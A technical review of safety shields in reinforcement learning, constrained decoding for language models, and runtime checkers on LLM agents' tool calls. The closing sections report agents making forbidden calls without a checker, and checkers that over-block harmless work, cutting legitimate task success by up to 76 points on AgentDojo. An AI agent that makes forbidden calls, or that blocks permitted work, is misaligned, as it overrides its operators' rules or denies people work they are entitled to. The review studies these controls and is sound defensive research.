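Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first comparisons of learners with and without a shield in 2017. Some of their learners stored values in a table, while others used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network.

| Environment | Learner | Rule | Effect of the shield on reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid of 9 × 9 cells | Tabular Q-learning | Never crash, and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Faster learning, same maximum |
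| Grid of 15 × 9 cells | Tabular Q-learning | Never hit a wall or a moving opponent | Higher reward with one version of the shield |
| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-network | Never hit a wall | Faster learning |
| *Seaquest* | Deep Q-network | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without a diver while there is enough oxygen | No change |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Limits on the water level and on valve switching | Same final reward, reached much sooner |

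The shielded agents broke no rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every domain. They do not state how many training runs each curve is based on, so small differences may be due to chance.

The car experiment shows how a shield can speed up learning. The car earns a reward for every step it moves clockwise around the block, and a crash brings a penalty and a restart. So early in training, an unshielded car makes many short drives that end at a wall, while a shielded car stays on the road and keeps collecting driving experience. The only information the shield needs is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away.

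A larger penalty was no substitute for the shield. On the smaller grid, the unshielded agent with ordinary penalties reached the maximum reward, but the one with large penalties did not. *Seaquest* was the only environment where the shield did not affect reward. RECREG later raised the average score there, but with a broader rule.

### Snake, and what happens when the shield comes off

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-player version of *Snake*. A player wins by eating all apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The rule is to avoid collisions. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn at the next crossing, looking 15 steps ahead.

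The simplest learner received a reward of 10 for an apple, 50 for a win and −100 for a loss. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without. But its only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not perceive the other snake or learn to avoid it. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of the information built into the shield.

The later experiments were fairer, because the learners were deep Q-networks that received the map and the positions of both snakes. Each trained for 270,000 steps in one of four ways:

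- without a shield;
- with a strict shield, which blocked every turn with a collision risk above 0.01;
- with the same strict shield and a penalty of 100 for each blocked turn;
- with a loose shield, which blocked only risks above 0.5, and the same penalty.

Könighofer and colleagues call a shield with such penalties "informed", because the agent receives feedback about blocked actions without having to try them.

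In one experiment, the rewards favoured caution: 30 for an apple, 100 for winning by eating apples, and −100 for a loss or a tie. All three shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. Among the informed agents, the one with the loose shield did slightly better. The strict shield's safety limit itself reduced the reward, because it kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

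The other experiment rewarded recklessness, with only 10 for an apple but 100 for any win, including by cutting off the opponent. Again, all the shielded agents earned more during training. Könighofer and colleagues then played 1,000 games with each finished policy, with and without a strict shield:

| Training | Reward without shield | Wins without shield | Reward with shield | Wins with shield |
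| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with feedback | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Loose shield, with feedback | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

With a shield in place, the way the agent had trained made little difference to its reward. The policy trained without a shield earned within 2 points of the best one. No policy got stuck as the robot did at the fork, because a snake that cannot turn one way takes another corridor and soon faces a different situation.

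When run without a shield, the agent trained without one was clearly the best. Feedback on blocked turns closed about half the gap in reward for the strict shield. It helped much less with the loose shield, which blocked fewer turns and so gave less feedback.

The poor results without a shield have several possible causes. An agent without feedback never experiences the consequences of a blocked turn, so it may rate that turn as highly as any other. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that feedback can also confuse the agent, because the penalty follows a turn that might lead to a collision later, not the collision itself. The shielded agents had also learned to focus on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples, which makes sense while a shield prevents collisions but is dangerous without one.

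Könighofer and colleagues average their curves over many games but do not report how many times they repeated the training. The differences between the shielded agents could therefore partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The drop after removing the shield is more convincing because it appeared for all three shielded agents and in both experiments.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

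Shields help more when the agent lacks information. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested a shield in six grid environments where the agent receives only partial or noisy observations. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. It also keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach the goal.

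The experiments compared five deep learning algorithms and focused on REINFORCE, a simple method that updates the policy after complete episodes. Each evaluation averaged the reward over ten episodes.

In the *Obstacle* maze, the reward is −1 for each step, −1,000 for a trap and +1,000 for the exit. Without a shield, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore started with many examples of success, while the unshielded learner had mostly seen failures.

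Large penalties can also make an unshielded learner too cautious. In *Avoid*, the agent earns 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner, loses 1,000 if a patrol catches it and loses 1 per step. The best policy earns 991, but the unshielded agent learned to stay in its corner for all 100 steps, for a total of −100. Suppose an attempt to cross succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in capture. Ignoring the step penalties, it earns 2,000*q* − 1,000 on average, which is better than staying put only if *q* exceeds 0.45. An agent early in training is unlikely to succeed that often.

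The shield's advantage came from more than the information it used. In *Obstacle*, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent everything the shield used: the observation, the list of possible states and the list of actions the shield would block. A shielded agent that received only the observation did far better. The unshielded agent had to learn from its own crashes what the list of blocked actions meant.

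The differences in final reward depended on the environments combining rare rewards with poor observations. When the researchers let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six environments, even without a shield.

Carr and colleagues also tried switching the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. The agent continued to learn in both cases. The table gives the number of violations, at most one per episode, averaged over the six environments.

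| Shield | During 5,000 episodes of learning | After learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The shield was still blocking some actions as it faded during learning, so the count of 27 violations in that period depends partly on the shield. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence that the agent itself had learned to behave safely.

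These results seem to contradict the *Snake* experiments, where agents trained under a shield did worse after its removal. But Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield and tested the policy without further training, while Carr and colleagues let the agent keep learning from its mistakes as the shield disappeared. Unshielded agents also learned to play *Snake* well, but under partial observability they often never learned to reach the goal, so a shielded start was a bigger advantage there.

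In *Evade*, where an agent has to reach an escape door without being caught by a faster robot, the shield raised the final reward only slightly. A random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so even the shielded learner needed an average of 12 or 13 episodes to get its first reward. The shield rarely blocked anything, and most of the actions it did block would have been harmless in practice.

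In *Refuel*, the shield could lower the reward. A rover earns 10 for crossing a grid with noisy controls and limited fuel. If it might drift too far from a charging station, the shield makes it return to recharge. In very short episodes, the unshielded rover often reached the goal in fewer than 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded rover ran out of time. The disadvantage disappeared in longer episodes, which left time for several attempts. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), on the same kind of problem, also notes that an agent that strictly obeys a rule may earn less than an unconstrained one.

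### Drones and slippery grids

Recent experiments use standard modern software and report averages over five runs. In their 2024 survey, Koenighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone with PPO in two grid worlds. In both worlds, the drone received a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for crashing, and a small penalty for each step.

In one environment, another drone was flying nearby, and the shield was designed on the assumption that this drone would try to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed and reached a good policy in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

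In the other world, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5% in each cell. The shields limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more than the unshielded agent, which flew along a narrow gap close to the buildings. Most of the benefit therefore came from ruling out the most dangerous routes. Removing the last few per cent of risk, with a limit of 0, forced the drone to fly all the way around the building, and its final reward was lower than with the other two shields.

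In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern in grid worlds based on the MiniGrid library. On a slippery cliff, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into lava, and it slips with a probability of 0.1. With shields set to risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

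In their other environment, an opponent patrols the grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for being captured, and -0.01 for each step. The shielded agent, which was not allowed to take any risk, quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. The difference was larger than in the drone experiment, where the unshielded agent caught up. Both environments were small, and the researchers had a complete model of each, so the shield's designers already knew things that an unshielded agent had to learn by trial and error.

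### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

These experiments used different kinds of intervention. Masking is another name for pre-shielding. Among post-shields, replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, while projection swaps it for the closest safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods in 2022 on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. The agents had to keep the machine close to a target position, and the rule required them to keep it within a region from which a controller could always keep it safe. All three methods prevented every violation, but the unshielded quadrotor agents still broke the rule after their rewards had levelled off.

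On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and led to the least intervention. Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. If the agent proposes several unsafe actions in a row, its choices can quickly become very limited. A random safe action usually lies further inside the set and gives the agent more varied experience.

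The researchers had to implement masking with a set of safe actions that had the same centre as the full range, which put masking at a disadvantage in this test. For example, if the full range is from −1 to 1 and the safe actions are those from −0.2 to 1, the largest usable set is from −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes two thirds of the safe actions. Any reward lost in this way is over-blocking cost, and a better masking method could avoid it.

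*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested masking methods that can handle action sets of other shapes. On the Seeker task, where on average about 70% of actions were available, masking clearly outperformed replacement. On two quadrotor tasks, replacement and the better masking methods reached similar final rewards, though one masking method learned faster. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the 2022 benchmark for the view that replacement performs best. Given the later results, that ranking looks specific to the benchmark's tasks and the early version of masking it used.

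The comparison also depends on what the learner records after an intervention. Krasowski and colleagues tested four options on the quadrotor:

| Recorded after an intervention | With replacement | With projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed action and observed reward | Good | Much worse than replacement |
| Proposed action and observed reward minus a penalty | Best | Best |
| Executed action and observed reward | Worse than the first option | Better than the first option |
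| Both the penalised proposal and the executed action | Worse than the first option | Better than the first option |

Agents using replacement or projection with a penalty earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. A constant penalty was enough in these tasks, although Krasowski and colleagues warn that agents might exploit it in other tasks.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, which estimates future reward, on the executed action. The benchmark supports this advice only for some algorithms. PPO is an on-policy method, so its training data should come from the current policy, but a replacement action may be one the policy would rarely choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the executed action only with off-policy methods, which can learn from actions chosen in other ways.

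Krasowski and colleagues' survey of earlier work also suggests that the choice of replacement action matters. In one study of energy systems, a fixed fail-safe controller gave better performance than random safe actions. They say random actions might do better in other cases, and they leave open which replacement strategy is best for complex tasks.

### How the rewards favour the shield

Researchers often claim that shielding improves learning as well as safety. Whether an experiment can support this claim depends on how its designers rewarded success and penalized violations.

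Suppose reaching the goal earns G, a violation ends the episode and costs P, and each step costs c. A shortcut that saves *d* steps but leads to a violation with probability *p* changes the expected reward by roughly

c·d − p·(G + P).

The shortcut is worthwhile only if it saves more than p(G + P)/c steps. In Pranger and Könighofer's grid with the patrolling opponent, G and P are both 1 and c is 0.01, so a shortcut with a 5% risk must save more than 10 steps. In *Obstacle*, G and P are 1,000 and c is 1, so a shortcut with the same risk must save more than 100 steps, but episodes last at most 100 steps.

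With such rewards, even the best unshielded policy gains little by breaking the rule. The constraint cost is therefore close to zero, and the experiments mainly compare policy costs, which a shield can reduce considerably. But we can't infer anything from this result about tasks where breaking the rule increases reward.

The penalties also affect the learning curves directly, so a gap between two curves can reflect the penalties alone. In *Obstacle*, an agent that hits a trap in 10% of episodes averages about 200 less reward than one that always reaches the exit, even if their successful routes are identical. Plotting task success and violations separately would make it easier to tell whether the shielded agent has learned the task any better.

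In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, how unshielded PPO compares with an agent using one of the masking methods depends on how the experiment handles a limit on the power an agent may use. When violations reset the environment, PPO did much worse than the masked agent, because the resets came too often for it to learn anything useful. When the researchers removed the limit, PPO earned slightly more reward than the masked agent, but it almost always used actions outside the permitted set.

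Unshielded agents also received more reward than shielded ones in Brorholt and colleagues' gravity-well task and in the short episodes of *Refuel*. *Refuel* has no explicit penalty for violations, and a rover that runs out of fuel loses only the chance of a reward it might not have reached anyway.

A shield therefore tends to help when violations cut episodes short, rewards are rare and the safe route also earns high reward. It tends to reduce reward when the best route passes close to danger or when caution takes more time than the agent has. Koenighofer and colleagues add that visiting unsafe states can help an agent learn its task, so a restrictive shield may slow learning even if the best policy is safe. The *Snake* agents without feedback fit this account, though the loss appeared only when they had to play without a shield.

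### Physical robots and vehicles

Few researchers have tested these methods on real machines. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning and mark only a handful as including physical experiments, among them work with robot arms and a small F1TENTH racing car. They report no rewards from these tests. They argue that their own simulation results probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often control complex machines with simple models that allow for disturbances. Their argument is plausible for the safety guarantee, but it does not show how much reward a real machine would lose.

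According to Krasowski and colleagues, a 2019 study by Fisac and others argues that correcting actions by moving as far as possible from danger gives better performance in uncertain real environments than projection. Markgraf and colleagues report that quadrotor hardware experiments in 2025 supported a finding from simulation that agents trained with a penalty proportional to the size of each correction often outperform agents trained with a constant penalty or none. Both studies compare shielding methods with each other, so neither shows how much reward a robot would have earned without a shield.

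That comparison is hard to make outside a simulator. The unshielded agents of Carr and colleagues broke the rule in 63% of their training episodes, and few laboratories could afford to let a robot crash that often. It would be cheaper to train policies in simulation and then run them on the robot with and without the shield, at speeds where a collision does little damage. This would measure the reward lost in operation, but not the shield's effect on learning.

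## Language models restricted by automata

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few other characters, so it is a learned policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are the possible next tokens. Comparing shielded and unshielded behavior is expensive with a robot but inexpensive with a language model, because malformed text does no damage.

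Developers often need text in a strict format, such as an SQL query or a JSON record. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by acting as a pre-shield. Before the model chooses each token, constrained decoding masks the tokens that would make valid text impossible, setting their probabilities to zero.

### From characters to tokens

An automaton for a format usually reads characters, but a token can contain several characters, and its boundaries may not match those of the format's units. In the function call foo(x="bar"), for example, one token may cover the name x, the equals sign and the opening quotation mark. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, solve this with a second automaton that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Combining the two gives an automaton that reads tokens directly and moves from state *q* to state *q′* on a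 token exactly when the token's characters take the original automaton from *q* to *q′*.

Suppose a valid text consists of "foo", repeated one or more times, and then "d". The model's only tokens are "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food". The joint automaton has four states:

| State | Text so far | Allowed tokens and next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Empty | "f" → 1, "foo" → 2, "food" → 3 |
| 1 | Ends in a single "f" | "oo" → 2 |
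| 2 | Ends in "foo" | "f" → 1, "foo" → 2, "food" → 3 |
| 3 | Complete | Only the end of the text |

Decoding then repeats three steps:

1. Look up the tokens that the current state allows and mask all others.
2. Rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and sample a token.
3. Move the automaton to the state that this token leads to.

Computing the table is easier than computing the water tank's shield. There is no opponent because the model chooses every token, so a token is safe if at least one valid text can follow it. Some formats need more than a finite automaton. JSON allows brackets to be nested to any depth, and a finite automaton has too few states to record every possible depth. Koo and colleagues therefore extend the method to automata with a stack.

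A masked model can also extend a valid prefix forever without completing it, for instance by opening one bracket after another. Requiring the text to end eventually is a liveness rule, and a limit on the number of tokens turns it into a safety rule. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the limit to find the states from which the text can still end in time. They tested this on function calls with Llama 3.1 8B and a limit of 128 tokens. The output met the JSON format in about 95% of cases with ordinary masking and in all cases with the limit built into the mask, and the two methods were almost equally fast.

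### Why masking changes more than validity

Suppose a text has two letters and the second must be *b*. The model starts with *a* with probability 0.9 and with *b* with probability 0.1. It writes *b* after *a* with probability 0.01, and *b* after *b* with probability 0.9.

The mask leaves the first letter alone, because a valid text can start with either. It then forces the second letter to be *b*. The result is "ab" 90% of the time, although the unmasked model almost never writes it:

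| Text | Model alone | Model conditioned on validity | Masked model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ab" | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.9 |
| "bb" | 0.090 | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| Invalid texts | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows what happens if we let the model write freely and discard every invalid text. Valid texts have a total probability of 0.099, so "ab" makes up 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of what remains.

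Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let P(v) be the model's probability for the next token *v*, given the text so far. Let Φ(v) be the probability that the model, writing without a mask after *v*, will finish with a valid text. The probability of *v* given that the whole text turns out valid is then

P(v) · Φ(v) / Σ P(u) · Φ(u), summed over all tokens *u*.

In the example, Φ(a) is 0.01 and Φ(b) is 0.9. The weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for *a* and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for *b*, which gives the 9% in the table. Masking uses the same formula but replaces Φ with 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking is exact only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens.

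The distortion can be large. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because a first digit of 0 left 00000 as the only option. Nie and colleagues measured the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. For Qwen3-8B, the distance between masking and conditioning was between 0.17 and 0.68 on small JSON formats, and 0.996 on balanced brackets.

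Whether the correction increases reward depends on how good the model's preferences are. Suppose "bb" is the right answer and earns a reward of 1. The model's expected reward is 0.09 alone, 0.1 with the mask and 0.91 with the correction. The mask permits "bb", so there is no over-blocking cost, and the correction reduces the policy cost from 0.9 to 0.09. But if "ab" is the right answer, the expected reward is 0.9 with the mask and only 0.09 with the correction.

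### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Rejection sampling, which discards invalid texts, gives exactly the right distribution but can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of Llama 3.1 8B's 500 attempts to write test files for a database program were valid.

Computing Φ directly is also impractical. Standard algorithms can find the probability of obeying a rule in a small MDP, but a language model's probabilities depend on the entire text so far. The product would therefore need a separate state for every possible text, even if the rule's automaton had only two states. Nie and colleagues prove that computing Φ for general context-free grammars is as hard as the hardest counting problems, even if every token has a fixed probability.

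Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, approximates Φ using earlier samples. It starts with a weight of 1 for every allowed token. Suppose its first sample in the two-letter example is "ab". Drawing this sample reveals that invalid letters have 99% of the probability after *a*, so the algorithm lowers the weight of *a* to 0.01. The next sample then starts with *a* with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. Once the algorithm has also sampled "bb", both weights are exact.

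For long texts, convergence can take thousands of samples. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B on programming tasks that used either bit operations or text strings. On tasks that both methods could solve, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking for bit operations and 73% less often for strings.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked sample and improve it step by step. At each step, they cut the text at a random point, write a new ending under the mask, and decide whether to keep the new text by comparing the model's probabilities for the two texts and correcting for how often masking proposes each. The simplest version of the method, which rewrites the whole text, always accepts a change from "ab" to "bb" but accepts the reverse only once in 90 attempts. After many steps, "ab" appears 9% of the time.

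Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, speed up rejection sampling without making it less exact. After each attempt, their algorithm, CARS, records all the invalid tokens it has found along the way and removes them from later attempts. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on Spider, a set of questions that a model must translate into SQL:

| Method | Correct queries | Attempts per query |
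| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Step-by-step improvement | 56.9% | 10.00 |

Correcting the distortion thus gained about 5 percentage points with little extra computation. Spider is a favourable case because about half of the model's unmasked queries were already valid. CARS works poorly when a violation appears only late in the text, because each failed attempt then rules out very little.

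Other methods estimate Φ in advance. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model with a fixed number of hidden states, to imitate the language model. Its product with the rule's automaton is small enough for them to calculate the probability of a valid ending. They use these estimates to choose among several texts the language model generates in parallel. On 500 Spider questions, this raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight parallel texts, but lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% with a single text. Generation was 3 to 10 times slower than without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

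Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use a small classifier instead. Trained on 1,000 unmasked texts per grammar, it predicts Φ from the candidate token and information that masking software already tracks. On bit-operation tasks, it brought the distribution four to five times closer to the conditioned one than masking did, at nearly the same speed. They measured only this distance, not whether the answers were better.

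Estimates of Φ have to be very accurate when valid endings are rare. Nie and colleagues show that if no estimate is off by more than δ, the next-token distribution is within δ/(Φ̄ − δ) of the correct one, where Φ̄ is the average of Φ under masking. In the two-letter example Φ̄ is 0.099, so errors of 0.01 could shift the probabilities by up to 0.11. If Φ̄ were 0.001, the bound would be useless for errors of that size because δ would be larger than Φ̄.

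Another approach is to adapt the model to the mask by training under it, as a robot trains under its shield. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model writes every training text under the mask and is rewarded for the finished text.

### Accuracy under format limits

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats generally reduced performance more. But a format can affect an answer through the added instructions in the prompt, through the mask that enforces it, or by leaving no room for intermediate steps.

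To give the model room to reason, *CRANE* (2025) lets it write free text and applies the mask only between two markers that enclose the formal expression.

Benchmarks from this period often focused on format. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares six constrained-decoding systems by how many real-world JSON formats they support and how reliably their output complies. Compliant output can still contain wrong values, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also scores the accuracy of each value.

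Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. They gave six open-weight models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and requested answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The averages were:

| Condition | Answers in valid format | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | Not applicable | 61.5% |
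| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for a format, and a mask enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Nearly three quarters of the loss came from the prompt, so better sampling under the mask could recover only a small part of it. The loss was largest when the format made the model's answers much shorter or longer than usual.

In one case, though, the mask caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano solved 88.9% of the mathematics problems in free text and lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML. With the mask, it lost 59.4 points, because it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer. It lost nothing with a JSON mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

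Without a mask, three recent closed models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did slightly better on average with a format than in free text. The open-weight models recovered most of their losses when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. All the models date from 2024 or 2025 and most are small, so the strongest current models may not have the same losses.

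Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking is harmless if the comparison is fair. Suppose the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, the format permits the right answer, and an answer in any other format counts as wrong. The mask then changes the probability of the right answer from P to

P / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* of that answer. No Z_t exceeds 1, so the probability cannot fall. In the two-letter example, the probability of "bb" rises from 0.09 to 0.09/(1 × 0.9) = 0.1. This is consistent with the distortion, because 0.1 is still far below the 0.91 that conditioning achieves.

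The results from Lee and colleagues do not contradict the theorem either. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from malformed text, so a right answer in the wrong format could still count. Their mask also applied to the reasoning, which the theorem holds fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theorem on a task in which models join the last letters of several names. For six Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, masking only the final answer raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The mask also excluded answers that could not be right, such as those of the wrong type or length. Four of the six models did 13 to 21 points worse when they had to reason inside a masked JSON record than when they reasoned freely before a masked answer.

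The effects also depend on the strength of the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a prompting technique can have no effect on strong models and severely harm weaker ones. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But weaker models can also gain more from the guarantee. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that matched the target programming language helped Gemma 2 2B more than Qwen 2.5 32B.

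Almost all of the accuracy lost in these experiments is policy cost. The formats permit the right answer, so a policy that always wrote it would lose no accuracy.

### Rules on the order of tool calls

Agents built on language models act through tool calls, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. Masking tokens can ensure that a call is well formed, but whether the agent may make it can depend on earlier calls. "No payment before approval" is a regular safety rule, which LTL expresses as

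G ¬pay ∨ (¬pay U approve).

For a rule that forbids paying an invoice before approval, the automaton starts in a state where payment is forbidden and moves to one where it is allowed once approval arrives. If every invoice needs its own approval, the checker runs one copy of the automaton per invoice. A checker that blocks forbidden calls before they run is a shield, but it usually returns a refusal instead of choosing a replacement action, and the agent can then try something else.

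Some rules depend on what a tool returned, such as whether a request for approval succeeded. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rules may refer only to the results of past calls. The checker can therefore always decide whether to allow a call before it runs, and the call's result cannot turn a permitted history into a violation.

Agents already follow most such rules without a checker. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated business software, 165 of which had explicit prohibitions. In 91.2% of 2,640 trials on these 165 tasks, the agents broke none of the prohibitions. Most failures came from unfinished work, which a checker that only blocks calls cannot fix.

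*LEANGUARD* (2026) measures both violations and success on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Its checker enforces policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs:

| Condition | Forbidden calls that ran | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checker | At least 33 | 72.7% |
| Checker that refuses with feedback | 0 | 70.9% |
| Checker that only refuses | 0 | 68.9% |

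The loss of 1.8 points with feedback could be due to chance, but the loss of 3.8 points without it was statistically significant. An agent that receives only a refusal is like the robot that cannot observe the state of its shield. With feedback, the checker's effect varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 points for Qwen3.5-2B to a loss of 6.5 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two versions of the checker stopped 1,702 calls in total, and 33 forbidden calls ran when no checker was used. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the 33 include only calls that changed the simulated company's records, and an agent may repeat a call after a refusal.

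A checker can even raise the success rate if a violation would have ruined the task anyway. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes how a forbidden call can silently corrupt a database so that the agent can no longer complete its task. *NOMOS* (2026) found such a gain on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where blocking an improper cancellation gave the agent a chance to find another solution. The gain was mainly in reliability. As a share of the single-attempt success rate, the rate of succeeding in all five attempts rose from 51% to 67%. As in many of the simulation experiments, the reward already penalised violations, so obeying the rule reduced the reward only slightly.

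The retail tasks showed no such gain. One rule there allows only a single modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the delivery address. A checker that enforces only the written rule does not prevent this, because changing the items is permitted and the checker has no information about what the customer still needs.

Checkers reduce task success much more when they cannot distinguish legitimate work from what they are meant to block. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents' resistance to malicious instructions, *NOMOS* reports that its checker reduced success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 points where those tasks had the same structure as an attack. This loss is due to over-blocking, since the blocked work was harmless.

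Automatically written policies can also be too strict. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy for each task and tracks the agent's earlier actions. On 20 tasks with four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with these policies and in 45 without them. Some runs failed because the policy generator had no access to the agent's environment, so its policies relied on wrong assumptions about the data or left out a tool the agent needed to read information.

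*Permission Denied* (2026) comes closest to separating the constraint cost from the policy cost. It tests coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under strict security rules based on standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Seven tasks (about 8%) have no solution that complies with the rules, so even a perfect agent would fail them. For each of the other 82, the researchers found at least one successful run that complied, which proves that the task can be done within the rules. Under the rules, the agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points on the full set. On the 82 solvable tasks, they still fell by between 2.4 points (Grok 4.5) and 13.5 points (Claude Sonnet 5). This remaining loss is policy cost, because a better agent could have completed the same tasks without breaking the rules.
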